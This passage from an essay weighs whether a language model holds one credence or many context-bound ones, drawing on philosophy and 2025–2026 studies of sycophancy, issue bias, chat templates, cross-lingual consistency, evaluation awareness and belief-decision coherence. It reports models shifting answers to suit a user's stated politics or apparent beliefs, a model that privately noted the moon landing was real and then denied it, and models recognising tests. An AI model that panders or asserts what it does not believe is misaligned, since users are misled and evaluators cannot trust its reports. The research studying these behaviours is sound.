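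These preferences are a kind of prior over documents. They resemble the weights P(x) in the average above, and the fact that a model writes about programming a quarter of the time doesn't show how confident it is in p. Two models with identical information about p could still write about programming at different rates. The text also often degenerated into repeated phrases, so it may not be a good sample from the model's distribution over documents.

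To get a credence in p from a near-empty input, a questioner would have to wait for the model to bring up p or ask about it. A questioner who asks must again choose a wording. Waiting would select the rare documents that discuss p, whose writers may have unusual views on it.

### Credences that belong to a conversation

Pluralists still need to explain what a user learns when a model answers 0.75. One proposal is that the credence belongs to the conversation. According to Chalmers, a system quasi-believes p if an observer could sensibly interpret its behaviour as that of a system that believes p. This definition leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are real beliefs. The standard is low enough that a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of an apartment can meet it.

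Chalmers also proposes that the quasi-beliefs belong to a thread, a series of processing steps linked because each receives the record of the conversation so far. He rejects the view that they belong to the abstract model. He also rejects the view that the user is talking to a particular machine, because successive replies in one conversation may come from computers in different cities. He compares threads to the characters in the television series *Severance*, in which a worker's office self and home self share a body but no memories.

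On this account, a fact-checker who answers 0.40 in one conversation doesn't contradict an assistant who answers 0.75 in another, just as two people who disagree don't contradict themselves. But this makes consistency very easy. If a user asks the two plain questions in separate conversations, the answers 0.75 and 0.60 don't contradict each other either, even though the assistant gives both and only the wording has changed. Anyone who considers this difference a fault in the model will want to attribute it to something that lasts longer than a conversation.

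*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) defends a stronger claim, that characters in conversations plausibly have real minds. It relies on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that a pattern is real if describing it lets us efficiently make predictions that would be impractical to make from a full physical description. On this theory, a character has beliefs if attributing them to it is the best way to predict the conversation.

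Keeling and Street's test case is a game of Dungeons & Dragons in which Roberta plays a ruthless queen and Callum plays a bard. Callum can predict the queen's behaviour from the queen's desires, but he can predict it at least as well from Roberta's desires and her ideas about the queen. Roberta's mind also explains what happens when she breaks character. Callum therefore doesn't need to suppose that the queen has a mind as well. Keeling and Street argue that a language model is different because it has no counterpart to Roberta. They think the model itself lacks a unified psychology, so the simplest good explanation attributes the mind to the character.

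They contrast such characters with Wilson, the volleyball that the castaway Chuck befriends in the film *Cast Away*. If Chuck's brother joined him on the island and each separately predicted what Wilson would do next, the ball's behaviour would not help them agree on a theory of Wilson's psychology. Two users of a chatbot, however, can each make a prediction, see the reply and correct their theories in the same direction.

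This argument supports the idea that beliefs belong to conversations, but it doesn't imply that every context is equal. Keeling and Street doubt that a model given only the instruction "You are a pirate" has a character rich enough to need a psychological explanation. Post-training gives the default assistant a much more detailed character. By this standard, a fact-checker prompted with one line may have no credence in p, only a tendency to produce sceptical phrases, while the assistant's 0.75 could be a real credence. A pluralist who accepts their theory would have to show that the fact-checker's answers form a rich pattern of their own.

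Their theory also makes a single answer weak evidence. Keeling and Street regard a character that no conversation has brought out as only a potential mind. A new conversation with just one question and the answer "yes" has barely begun to show a pattern. An interpreter would want to know whether the character also bets on p, draws conclusions from it and defends it when challenged. Keeling and Street allow that a character can gradually change its views over a long conversation and remain the same character, but a sudden jailbreak may replace it with a new one. A drop from 0.75 to 0.40 could therefore mean that the same character changed its view or that a new character replaced it, depending on how the drop came about.

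### A table from circumstances to answers

A pluralist can also attribute the credences expressed in every context to the model and give up only the idea that it has a single credence. The philosophers Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo describe people in a similar way. Someone who can't think of an English word ending in "mt" may agree immediately that "dreamt" is one, so saying simply that this person does or doesn't know this would be misleading. Elga and Rayo represent such a fragmented state of mind by a family of credence functions, each tied to the conditions in which the person has to choose.

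The table in the running example has this form, with one row per context. Nobody has to decide which row is the real one, just as nobody has to decide whether the person really knows the word.

The difficulty is that a model can receive an almost unlimited number of prompts, whereas a person's circumstances fall into a manageable number of kinds. A table with a row for every prompt would just list everything the model does. To explain anything, the table has to group many contexts into a few rows and correctly predict the answers in contexts that nobody has tried. If one row covered all neutral questions, however worded, and another covered all sceptical roles, a user could learn a lot about the model from the table. But it would be hard to justify calling the entries credences if every paraphrase needed its own row.

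Fragments of a human mind can also exchange information. A person who hears "dreamt" can then use it to answer the original question. A model can do the same within a conversation, while its earlier answer is still in the context. Separate conversations normally share nothing except the weights, so a model may never notice that two rows disagree.

### Whether honesty becomes relative to a conversation

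If credences belong to conversations, honesty also seems to belong to them. A character would be honest if it said what it believed, even if the model's other characters believed something else. Shanahan and colleagues take a similar view of falsehoods. They say that a chatbot that states a falsehood may be making something up, role-playing a truthful character with wrong information, or role-playing a deceiver. They expect made-up answers to vary a lot when a user regenerates them, and sincere mistakes to vary little.

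A deceiver's answers may also be stable, so the paper suggests comparing conversations. In its example, a base model plays a dishonest car dealer. One buyer knows the car's mileage but not its age, and another knows its age but not its mileage. The dealer lies to each buyer about what that buyer doesn't know, so someone who plays both buyers can detect the lies by comparing the dealer's answers.

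This test is harder to apply if each credence belongs to a single conversation. If the two conversations contain two dealers, each might sincerely believe what it tells its own buyer. Comparing their statements exposes a lie only if both dealers had the same information, which in this example they would get from a shared prompt. When no prompt supplies the facts, anyone using the test has to assume that something in the weights gives both characters the same belief.

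Pluralists can still recognise dishonesty within a conversation. For example, Claude Mythos 5.1 noted in its reasoning that the moon landing was real, then claimed otherwise in the same conversation. But pluralists can't call a model dishonest if it comes to sincerely believe whatever its current user wants to hear. Each of its characters would be honest, and the model would be useless as a source of information. A developer can forbid this by requiring that answers be true, or that they agree across conversations unless the evidence differs. A pluralist can accept both rules because neither mentions the model's own credence, but they require accuracy and consistency rather than honesty.

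### Whether the view proves too much about people

People also give different answers in different settings. A doctor may sound more confident with a patient than with a colleague, and people answer survey questions differently when the wording changes. If such variation showed that a model has no credence of its own, it would seem to show the same about the doctor.

This objection applies most strongly to the conditional argument, because everyone answers in some circumstances and with some background information. It applies less strongly to the mixture argument, which depends on probabilities that reflect who is likely to be writing. A doctor doesn't have to work out who she is before she can give an opinion.

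A pluralist can also point to other differences between the doctor and a chatbot. The doctor remembers what she told the patient when she talks to her colleague, and she may feel pressure to reconcile the two accounts. If she gets the disease herself, she has to act on one opinion. A chatbot starting a new conversation usually has no memory of the last one and nothing at stake in either. But these differences depend on the chatbot's design. A model with persistent memory that acted as an agent over many weeks would face some of the same pressure to settle on one credence.

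Elga and Rayo's approach accepts the comparison and treats human minds as fragmented too. On this approach, "her own credence" is a convenient phrase for people whose fragments mostly agree. Applied to models, this gives a more moderate pluralism, in which a model has its own credence in propositions on which its contexts agree. Chalmers holds a similar view of quasi-beliefs. He accepts that models are too inconsistent on some topics to have quasi-beliefs about them, but thinks a core of consistency is enough to ascribe many others.

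### How pluralists can explain agreement

Nearly every character that a model plays will answer "Paris" when asked for the capital of France. The choice of context then makes almost no difference, because the mixture formula takes an average, which always lies between the figures it combines. If one character has a credence of 0.98 and another 0.99, the output stays between those figures whatever the characters' weights. With the characters at 0.2 and 0.9, it could fall anywhere between those two. Pluralism and its rivals therefore give almost the same answer on settled facts, but differ on propositions like p.

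The formula doesn't explain why the characters agree. Shanahan and colleagues trace the answer "Paris" to the training text, which repeats the fact many times in settings where accuracy matters. A model can learn from this that almost any well-informed speaker would say "Paris". But someone who thinks the model has its own credence can reply that the characters agree because they all draw on the same information stored in the weights, and that "credence" was meant to refer to this stored information.

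This reply is less convincing once we consider characters who ought to be wrong. A model that writes convincingly as a medieval physician must have information about mistaken medical theories as well as correct ones, and about which speakers hold each theory. It could have this information without marking any theory as true. The model would then still be like a library, with a catalogue that lists each author's opinions.

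The catalogue is not enough when the model has to write a character described only as exceptionally intelligent or always right. The model then has to work out what is true, or at least what the best-informed people would say. Conjecture's essay reports that someone told a model to simulate a "supersmart" version of itself and immediately got the correct answer. One success is weak evidence, but it suggests that some characters make better use of the stored information than others. On a disputed p, a pluralist would record the supersmart character's answer as one more row in the table. A defender would say that this row deserves more attention than the rest, because the prompt is a request for the model's best estimate of the truth.

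## Whether an unmarked prompt is free of cues

Pluralists and defenders of a default context disagree partly about a factual matter, whether a plain question gives a model anything to react to besides the proposition. Even a plain question can contain clues about who is asking and what they want to hear.

### The asker a model infers

Researchers who give language models political questionnaires usually find that the models lean left. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), Törnberg and Schimmel suspected that part of this lean was sycophancy, the tendency to tailor answers to the user. In April 2026 they gave three standard questionnaires to six models (GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1). They used no system prompt, varied only what the asker said about themselves, and collected 30,990 responses.

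The main test used 500 items on which Democrats and Republicans differed most in the American Trends Panel, a US opinion survey. The default prompt contained only the question and its options. Other versions began with a sentence such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question."

Törnberg and Schimmel scored each answer by its distance from Democrats' survey answers and from Republicans'. The distance from a party is the average number of steps along the list of options between the model's choice and the choices of that party's respondents, divided by the largest possible number of steps. Suppose that 50% of Democrats choose the first of four options, 30% the second and 10% each of the others, and that the percentages for Republicans are in the reverse order. A model that picks the second option is 0.27 from the Democrats and 0.47 from the Republicans, and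 the two figures swap if it picks the third.

The table shows the range across the six models in the share of items closer to Democrats. The last column comes from a follow-up on the 30 most partisan items, in which the models also had to name the answer the asker wanted to hear.

| Stated identity of the asker | Items closer to Democrats | Asker wants the Democrat-coded answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
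| None (default) | 70–77% | 75% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

All six models crossed the midline for the conservative asker. Moving one step along the options can flip an item, as in the example, so a flip needn't be a complete reversal of opinion. On average, answers moved about 0.15 further from the Democrats on the 0-to-1 scale.

Törnberg and Schimmel also asked the models to describe the person behind the default question. The models described a researcher, pollster, academic or survey analyst in 94% of 353 descriptions, and cited the multiple-choice format as the clue in 91%. When the asker claimed to be a university researcher auditing AI, the share of items closer to Democrats changed by no more than 5 percentage points in any model, as one would expect if the models already assumed such an asker. They conclude that the default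 prompt isn't neutral and that political audits measure a model together with the asker it infers.

### Whether the inferred asker explains the default answers

The experiment clearly shows that models adjust to a stated conservative. It is weaker evidence that they adjust to an unstated researcher.

The 75% figure may have the opposite explanation, that the models' own answers shaped their guesses about what the asker wanted. The models named the asker's preferred answer and their own in the same reply, and a model that favours an answer might also name it as the one a researcher hopes to hear. The models also placed the default asker at 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), almost the midpoint. Such an asker has no obvious reason to want the Democrat-coded answer three times out of four.

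A ceiling effect makes it harder to infer from the two partisan cues that the models already took the default asker for a progressive. By Törnberg and Schimmel's measure, the shift towards Republicans was eight times the shift towards Democrats, but a share that starts at about 74% can rise by only 26 points, while it can fall by 74. Going by the midpoints of the ranges in the table, the progressive cue covered about 58% of the distance to 100%, and the conservative cue about 61% of the distance to zero.

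The distance measure adds to the imbalance. In the four-option example, a model that moves from the second option to the third gets 0.20 closer to the Republicans. Moving from the second to the first brings it no closer to the Democrats, because it gets closer to those who chose the first option but further from everyone else. A model with its own left-leaning views would also start near the ceiling. The weak effect of the progressive cue therefore doesn't show whether the default answers reflect the model's own views or its inference about the asker.

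Törnberg and Schimmel add that the models with the strongest default lean moved furthest for the conservative asker, with a correlation of 0.80 across the six. They argue that this points to accommodation, because a model that was only following instructions should resist more if it were more committed. But the same pattern would appear if the models treated the sentence as an order to answer like a conservative. They would all end up in roughly the same place, so those that started further left would have moved further. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that some instruction-following almost certainly contributes.

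A smaller test in the same paper provides the best evidence for a defender of default contexts. Three askers with no stated politics (an ordinary American, a student with civics homework and a retiree) changed the average distance from Democrats by between −0.01 and 0.04 on the 30 most partisan items, while the conservative asker changed it by 0.47. If models gave their default answers because they imagined a researcher was asking, a retiree should have changed those answers more. GPT-5 is a partial exception, since its distance rose from 0.17 to 0.32 for the ordinary American.

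The items also mostly concern opinions. One questionnaire includes an item on whether a freer market makes people freer, and a model can adapt its answer without misstating any fact. The experiment recorded chosen options, not probabilities. It shows that a question with nothing added contains cues, but it does not measure how much such cues would change a credence in a factual proposition.

### Defaults that hold across many requests

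If the survey format produced the left lean, the lean should be weaker in other kinds of request. In *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) tested eight models from 2024 on writing tasks. They took 3,916 templates, such as "write a blog about", from real conversations with chatbots and inserted 212 political issues into them. In the main test, each model responded five times to each issue in each of 1,000 templates. Another language model sorted the responses into six categories: only in favour, mostly in favour, neutral, mostly against, only against and refusal.

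Röttger and colleagues counted a default as clear if at least half of the responses fell into one category. This threshold is modest, since a stance that appears in only 55% of responses passes. Every model had a clear default on at least 70% of the issues. GPT-4o-mini had one on 180 of the 212 issues, staying neutral on 69 and taking a side on 111. On 17 of 20 issues with data on US voters, the models were closer to Democrats. A request for a blog post doesn't suggest that a pollster is asking, so the survey format probably isn't the main source of the lean toward Democrats.

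The defaults also affected how well the models followed instructions. The more often GPT-4o-mini wrote only in favour of something by default, the less often it wrote only against it when asked to (a correlation of −0.65). This suggests that the default reflects the model as well as the request.

Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, adapted the method for the Swedish election of September 2026, using 107 policy proposals, 77 templates and six newer models. The models had clear defaults on 46% to 79% of the proposals. The OpenAI model had the most clear defaults, 84, of which 77 were neutral. When a prompt asked for a text in favour of a proposal, 83% to 93% of responses complied, depending on the model, and when it asked for a text against, 97% to 99% did. This compliance is little evidence against a stable view, because a speechwriter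 can argue either side without changing their mind.

The supposedly neutral requests are a bigger problem. One example asks for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which already takes a side. No model had a clear default against any of the 107 proposals, although the list includes leaving the EU and abolishing a target for transport emissions. Bruinsma and colleagues describe introducing a third legal gender and repealing the Gender Recognition Act as pointing in opposite directions, yet five of the models averaged +0.83 on the first and +0.79 on the second, on a scale from −2 (against) to +2 (in favour). The wording probably produced much of that support, but it can't have produced all of it, because xAI's Grok scored −0.46 on the third legal gender and +1.92 on the repeal.

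If an answer stays the same across neutral wordings, it probably doesn't depend on one particular phrase, but it could still depend on something all the wordings share. The Swedish proposals all state that something should happen, and averaging over 77 templates doesn't remove the effect of that. Similarly, if a model infers much the same user from 1,000 different requests, its defaults will hold across all of them and still shift when a user claims to be a conservative Republican. The results of *IssueBench* and of Törnberg and Schimmel are therefore compatible.

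### What it takes to balance a question

A questioner can try to word a question neutrally, but this takes a lot of work. Triedman and Shmatikov (2025), in *MILLSTONE*, wanted to measure how arguments change a model's stance, so they needed questions that favoured neither side. They started with 107 debates from Encyclopaedia Britannica's ProCon website. The site's own questions favour one side, as in "Is a vegetarian diet better for us and society?" They had a language model restate each as an issue with two opposed positions, then put these into six templates, in three pairs. The templates in a pair differ only in which position comes first, so a preference for the first position should cancel out. Every template requires a choice between A and B, and each model answered each version 15 times.

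Even then, the five models that answered the full set chose the "pro" side more often than the "con" side on 58% to 79% of issues. They may have favored those positions on their merits, since ProCon's editors decide which side to call "pro".

Other results suggest that the balancing didn't fully work. On 6 of the 12 issues that divided the models most, Llama 3.1 8B took the "pro" side in exactly 83.3% of answers, or five in six. That would happen if one of the six templates reversed the answer every time. The template's wording might have caused this, or the researchers might have mixed up which letter stood for which side. The paper prints one template in which A stands for the position in favour, but its worked example of that template uses A for the position against.

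Wording a prompt so that it doesn't lean towards one answer may also strengthen the hint about who is asking. A forced choice between two carefully matched positions looks like a survey item, and the multiple-choice format led Törnberg and Schimmel's models to infer that a researcher was asking.

On some topics, a prompt without arguments can reveal less about a model's stance than one with arguments, because the model often refuses to take a side. Claude Opus 4 refused to take a side on gun control 83.3% of the time when the prompt contained no arguments, but almost never when it included some, even when equal numbers supported each side.

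### Text the questioner doesn't see

Even when a questioner adds nothing to a prompt, the chat template can add sentences that the questioner may not see. According to *Key Concepts*, part of the documentation for Alibaba's Qwen models, Qwen2.5 uses this default if the user supplies no system message: "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant." The default gives the model a name, a maker and a role. The current documentation states that there has been no default system message since Qwen3, so someone who tests both generations "without a system prompt" is testing them in different contexts.

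Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us* describes default system prompts as fairly common and notes that Qwen3 can still identify its maker without one. Dropping the default prompt removed a cue, but the model's identity was still encoded in its weights.

The date line in Llama's template can also be wrong, because the software that runs the model has to supply the date, and the template uses a fixed one if it doesn't. *Chat templates*, a guide from the model-hosting company SambaNova, reproduces the code, which sets the fixed date to 26 July 2024. Meta's example for Llama 3.1 gives December 2023 as the knowledge cutoff and 23 July 2024 as the date. A copy of the template hosted by Hugging Face shows that the cutoff and date appear even when the user writes no system message.

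A questioner who leaves the date unset in December 2026 therefore tells the model that its knowledge is seven months old, when it is actually nearly three years old. A model that reasons well from the false date will be too confident about whether someone still holds an office, but the date makes no difference to a question about the capital of France.

Developers may also write system prompts that directly address the topic. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* includes a system prompt for Llama 4 with an instruction not to refuse political prompts. Törnberg and Schimmel tested Llama 4 Maverick without a system prompt, so the model would receive the same political questions in a different context in a product that uses Meta's text.

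### The language of the question

Every question is in some language, and a model's confidence in a fact can depend on which one. Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Fact-Checking*, gave eight open-weight models 1,500 claims, half of them true, in eight languages. They subtracted the model's raw score for "FALSE" from its raw score for "TRUE". This difference, s, converts directly into a confidence that counts only those two words:

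$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

A difference of 1.10 corresponds to the 0.75 in the running example, and a difference of 0.41 to the 0.60.

Ahmad and colleagues measured how often a model scored a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing would give 0.5. Scores were on average 0.046 higher in English than in the other languages, but the gap was much larger for the smallest Llama model, which scored 0.857 in English and 0.523 in Arabic. Of the claims that the models judged correctly in English, they got 15.7% wrong in other languages. Flaws in the translations may account for part of this.

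Other studies find the same dependence. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) sampled open-ended answers from four models and found that the spread of answers to the same factual question varied with the language. The researchers randomised the wording, so one awkward phrase can't explain the result. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) reports that larger models know more trivia, but that several with more than 20 billion parameters still vary noticeably between languages.

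The effect is much smaller in some models. *SWORD* (2026) tested models on true and altered factual statements. On the altered statements, the responses of Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo split into Western and Asian language groups, while Gemini 2.5 Flash was stable throughout. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) put questions from Swiss popular votes to eight models in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of votes and Claude on 93.8%, but Mistral's model did so on only 50.0%. The votes concern political choices rather than facts, but these results suggest that the language of a prompt may have little effect on the answer, even though no prompt can be free of that cue.

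A defender could choose the language in which the model is most accurate, often English, but as with the fact-checker prompt, greater accuracy wouldn't make the answer the model's own. Some differences between languages are legitimate. A question about the legal driving age may reasonably get different answers in German and Japanese, because the language suggests which country the asker means. Ahmad and colleagues used the same claims in every language, so this explains few, if any, of the differences they found.

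### Whether a bare question looks like a test

People rarely open a conversation with "Is it the case that p?", so a model might treat the question as part of a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models transcripts from evaluations and from real use, and asked which kind each transcript was. They scored each model by the probability that it rates a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random transcript from real use. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest.

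The evaluation transcripts were more often short questions and answers, whereas the transcripts of real use included many coding sessions. The models may therefore have been partly recognising the bare question format. In support of this, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) discusses an earlier finding that probes trained to separate benchmark questions from ordinary chat mostly tracked the format of the prompt. However, a design that varied format and setting independently did find a real signal of being in an evaluation.

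Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they think about it unprompted. A model could also think that a question resembles an exam item without thinking that anyone is evaluating it, and *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) grades these two thoughts separately.

A model that takes p for an exam question may assume that p has a settled answer and become more confident in whichever side it favours. A model that thinks someone is checking its honesty may keep the same credence but report it more cautiously. It is unclear how large either effect would be.

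### Free of cues, or only of distorting ones

Any question has a language and a format, and a model can infer something about the asker from both. No context would therefore count as privileged if it had to be free of cues. A defender of default contexts can instead require only that the context contain no distorting cues, meaning cues that change the model's confidence in p without being evidence about p.

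A questioner can often apply this weaker condition by reading the prompt. The asker's political party and the language of the question have no bearing on when water boils. The date in Llama's template bears on many propositions, but a wrong date distorts the answers.

The condition is more useful for comparing contexts than for choosing one. If two contexts differ only in an irrelevant cue and the model gives different answers, at least one answer is distorted, but the condition doesn't identify which. Omitting the cue doesn't solve this, because the model may still answer as if a cue were present. Based on the midpoints from Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment, an even mix of progressive and conservative askers would get answers closer to Democrats on about 59% of items, while an unidentified asker gets them on about 74%. Neither balancing the cues nor omitting them obviously reveals the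 model's own view.

The two default contexts in the running example can't both meet even the weaker condition. Their difference in wording is not evidence about p, but it changes the answer from 0.75 to 0.60, so at least one of the questions contains a distorting cue. Neither question has added text, so checking for added text can't show which one.

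## Whether one plain question predicts what the model does elsewhere

A model's behaviour in other contexts might show whether a question distorts its answer, even if the question's text does not. Someone with a credence of 0.75 in p should usually accept an even bet on p, and should give about the same number when a friend asks. So if a model's answer to a plain question reports its own credence, that answer should help predict the model's choices and its answers to other prompts.

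### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder treat a belief as a hidden number that each answer reflects imperfectly. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains:

- A patient's details, such as age and body mass index. The model judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease.
- The transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf. The model judged one player.
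- The materials of a social science experiment. The model judged whether the average outcome would be higher in one condition than in the other.

They asked for 16 answers about each case. Three were direct judgments of probability: a number from 0 to 1, a phrase such as "somewhat likely" and a choice among five ranges. The other 13 were decisions. One was plain, such as whether to screen the patient. The remaining 12 set a threshold for acting in one of three ways: as a probability, as the cost of a missed case relative to a false alarm, or as a bet. For example, a bet that gains 2 points if the patient is ill and loses 1 point otherwise is worth taking when

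$$2p - (1-p) > 0, \quad \text{that is, when } p > \tfrac{1}{3}$$

so it should get the same response as an instruction to screen anyone whose risk is at least 33.3%.

Smolin and Wilder then assumed that a single number z lies behind all 16 answers to a case. For each decision j, the probability of acting depends on z through

$$\operatorname{logit} \Pr(a_j = 1) = \alpha_j + \beta_j \operatorname{logit}(z)$$

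where logit(z) is the log-odds, ln(z/(1 − z)), and β is positive, so a higher z always makes action more likely. They estimated α and β from one set of cases. For each new case, they inferred z from some of the answers and used it to predict the others.

These predictions would fail if a model's answers had nothing in common. For the most capable models, Smolin and Wilder put roughly 80% to 95% of pairs of cases in the right order, whether they predicted decisions from probability judgments or the reverse. Guessing would get 50%. Adding a second hidden number didn't improve the predictions. For these models, the predictions also stayed accurate on domains and forms of decision that they had left out when fitting the formula. Weaker models were much less predictable.

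To find out how much one answer predicts, researchers compared predictions from the reported number alone with predictions from all the other answers, counting only the improvement over guessing. Guessing puts 50% of pairs in the right order. If the other answers put 90% in the right order and the number alone puts 87%, the improvements are 40 and 37 points, so the number alone achieves 37/40, or about 93%, of the improvement. This share was above 90% for the best models and considerably lower for weak ones.

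This is the strongest evidence so far that a direct question can measure something that also guides a model's decisions. But the model was prompted to reason before giving a number, so the result doesn't extend to the probability it assigns to "yes" immediately after a bare question. Smolin and Wilder also compared the number with the other answers combined, so their result doesn't show that the number is the best single measure.

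A model can also rank patients correctly while reporting the wrong probabilities, for example by doubling the odds in every report. The method can't detect this directly, because it sets the scale of z so that the reported numbers are right on average, but the model's decisions provide a check. In all three forms of the decision, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model tested, switched from declining to acting near the instructed thresholds. Weaker models often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision in another form. Smolin and Wilder note that risk aversion could explain this, so it doesn't necessarily mean the models' beliefs are incoherent.

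Every prompt about a given patient also contained the same details, so a model that worked out its view afresh each time would be as predictable as one with a stored opinion. This doesn't count against attributing a belief about the patient to the model, but it makes the result less informative about a proposition like p in the running example, where the prompt supplies no evidence and the model has to rely on its training.

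Smolin and Wilder limit their conclusions to one-off decisions about yes-or-no matters. They accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs.

### How much depends on the reasoning

A model that reasons before answering can reach different credences from the same plain question. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain, without asking for a number. They then asked for a number five times after each piece. About half of the variation in the numbers for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning.

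A further test used answers given after one piece of reasoning to predict answers given after another. The predictions were still better than chance, but generally worse than when both sets of answers followed the same reasoning. So a model's opinion about a case is partly shared across runs and partly formed within each run.

This complicates the idea of a default context. The reasoning is part of the model's context when it gives its number, so two runs that start from the same plain question answer in different contexts. A defender of the idea could average the answers over many runs. How much this matters in practice depends on how large the variation is, which can't be determined from the figure of one half because that is only a share of the variation.

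### Whether a decision reveals more than the report

A reported probability may predict decisions well and still leave out something the model acts on. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, propose a test for this. If the report P contains everything the model has to go on about whether a patient is ill, then the decision a should add no information about the true state θ once P is known:

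$$a \perp \theta \mid P$$

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of". Suppose a model reports 0.30 for each of 200 patients, 60 of whom are ill, and diagnoses the disease in 100 of the 200.

| Decision | Patients | Ill if the report is sufficient | Ill if the report is insufficient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnoses the disease | 100 | 30 | 45 |
| Doesn't diagnose it | 100 | 30 | 15 |

In the last column, the model's decisions partly separate ill patients from healthy ones, although it reports the same risk for all of them. The model must be using information that the reported risk leaves out. Its preferences can't explain this, because a cautious model would diagnose more people at a reported risk of 0.30 than a bold one, but caution alone wouldn't pick out the ones who are ill.

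A report can also pass this test without being calibrated. If 50 patients in each group were ill, the report of 0.30 would be much too low but still sufficient.

Yamin and colleagues applied the test to DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning effort. They used four tasks of 200 cases each, on heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants. They asked for the probability and the decision in separate contexts, so that neither answer could influence the other. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the strict test.

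They measured the size of the failures by predicting illness from the report alone and then from the report and the decision together. Adding the decision reduced the squared error by 15% on average for Llama and by 5% to 6% for the other models. The reduction was close to zero on several tasks.

Yamin and colleagues call the discrepancies small for the strongest models. For scale, adding the decision in the last column of the invented table reduces the squared error from 0.21 to 0.1875, or by 11%. A 5% reduction would correspond to about 40 ill patients in one group and 20 in the other. That difference would matter to a doctor who saw only the reported number. However, the real average reductions are uncertain, and two of them are statistically compatible with no reduction.

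Failing the strict test isn't strong evidence against a single underlying credence. A model with a steady credence could still fail the test if its report and its decision were both slightly noisy readings of that credence, because two readings contain more information than one. When the researchers repeated the same prompt, the reports varied with a standard deviation of about 0.1.

Yamin and colleagues also checked that models move towards diagnosis as their reported probability rises. This held at least weakly in 15 of the 16 combinations, all except Llama on fever. They prove that if a model passes both tests, its behaviour matches that of some roughly rational agent who holds the reported probability. They point out that passing is closer to failing to refute the report than to confirming it, since a sophisticated deceiver could also pass.

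Smolin and Wilder later ran a related test on newer models and found that the decisions of capable models added little once z was held fixed. But they inferred z from all 16 answers, including the decision under test, so their test is easier to pass than a test of the reported number alone.

### Reports that stay the same for the wrong reason

The confidence numbers in Matta and colleagues' test were stable only because they were almost always near certainty. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) checked more widely whether stable confidence is also informative. They tested ten methods of estimating confidence on 11 models and four sets of factual questions. They kept each question the same but worded the instruction around it in ten ways, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question".

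The robustness score is 1 minus the average standard deviation of the confidence across wordings. Averaged over the models, stated confidence scored 0.99 and 0.98 on two of the question sets, so rewording the instruction typically changed stated confidence by only about 0.01 to 0.02.

They also measured sensitivity, which is how much more the confidence differs between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning. If a model names Paris as a country's capital in eight samples and Lyon in two, and reports a confidence of 0.95 every time, at least one of those reports is badly wrong, but the reported confidence can't be used to tell which. On the same two question sets, stated confidence had a sensitivity of only 0.03 and 0.07. Asking the model whether its answer was true, and reading off the probability of "True", was slightly less robust (0.95 and 0.93) but much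 more sensitive (0.18 and 0.25).

Some insensitivity is reasonable, because a model may be equally unsure of two rival guesses. But on PopQA, one of the two datasets, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 0.61, so the reports can't have expressed doubt sensibly.

The robustness figures also overstate the method's robustness, because Xia and colleagues compared only wordings that produced equivalent answers and left out any that changed the answer itself. They also didn't reword the questions, so the figures don't cover the effect of asking "Is it true that p?" instead of "Is it the case that p?". Their models, which include GPT-4o, are older than the best models in Smolin and Wilder's tests, which reported numbers that did vary usefully from case to case.

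### What the user seems to believe

None of these tests gives the model a user with an opinion, but Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) do so in *Pander Score*. They wrote 349 propositions on subjects from nutrition to the paranormal and had two language models generate about 32 prompts for each, written as if by users who seemed to believe the proposition, doubt it or have no view. Törnberg and Schimmel's users stated a political identity and asked mostly about matters of opinion, whereas these users revealed their view of the proposition itself, and many of the propositions were factual.

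The same two models then estimated the credence v that each prompt implied and the credence c that each reply expressed. They also screened out prompts that contained new evidence, because a change of mind in response to evidence isn't pandering. For each proposition, the researchers fitted the line

$$\operatorname{logit}(c) = \alpha + \beta \operatorname{logit}(v)$$

A model's Pander Score is its average β multiplied by 100. A score of 0 means the user's opinion makes no difference on average, and a score of 100 means the reply moves as far as the user's opinion does, measured in log-odds.

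Among the flagship models, scores in ordinary conversation ranged from +1 for Claude Fable 5 to +28 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. The researchers also used prompts that assign a task, such as drafting a sign that repeats a health claim, and kept only those where a false premise would matter. All 18 models scored higher on these prompts than in ordinary conversation, and the flagships scored between +17 and +70.

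Suppose a model expresses a credence of 0.75 to a user with no apparent view. The fitted line then gives these figures for other users:

| Model and type of prompt | Score | User's apparent credence 0.10 | User's apparent credence 0.90 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5, conversation | +1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Claude Fable 5, task | +19 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| GLM-5.2, conversation | +28 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
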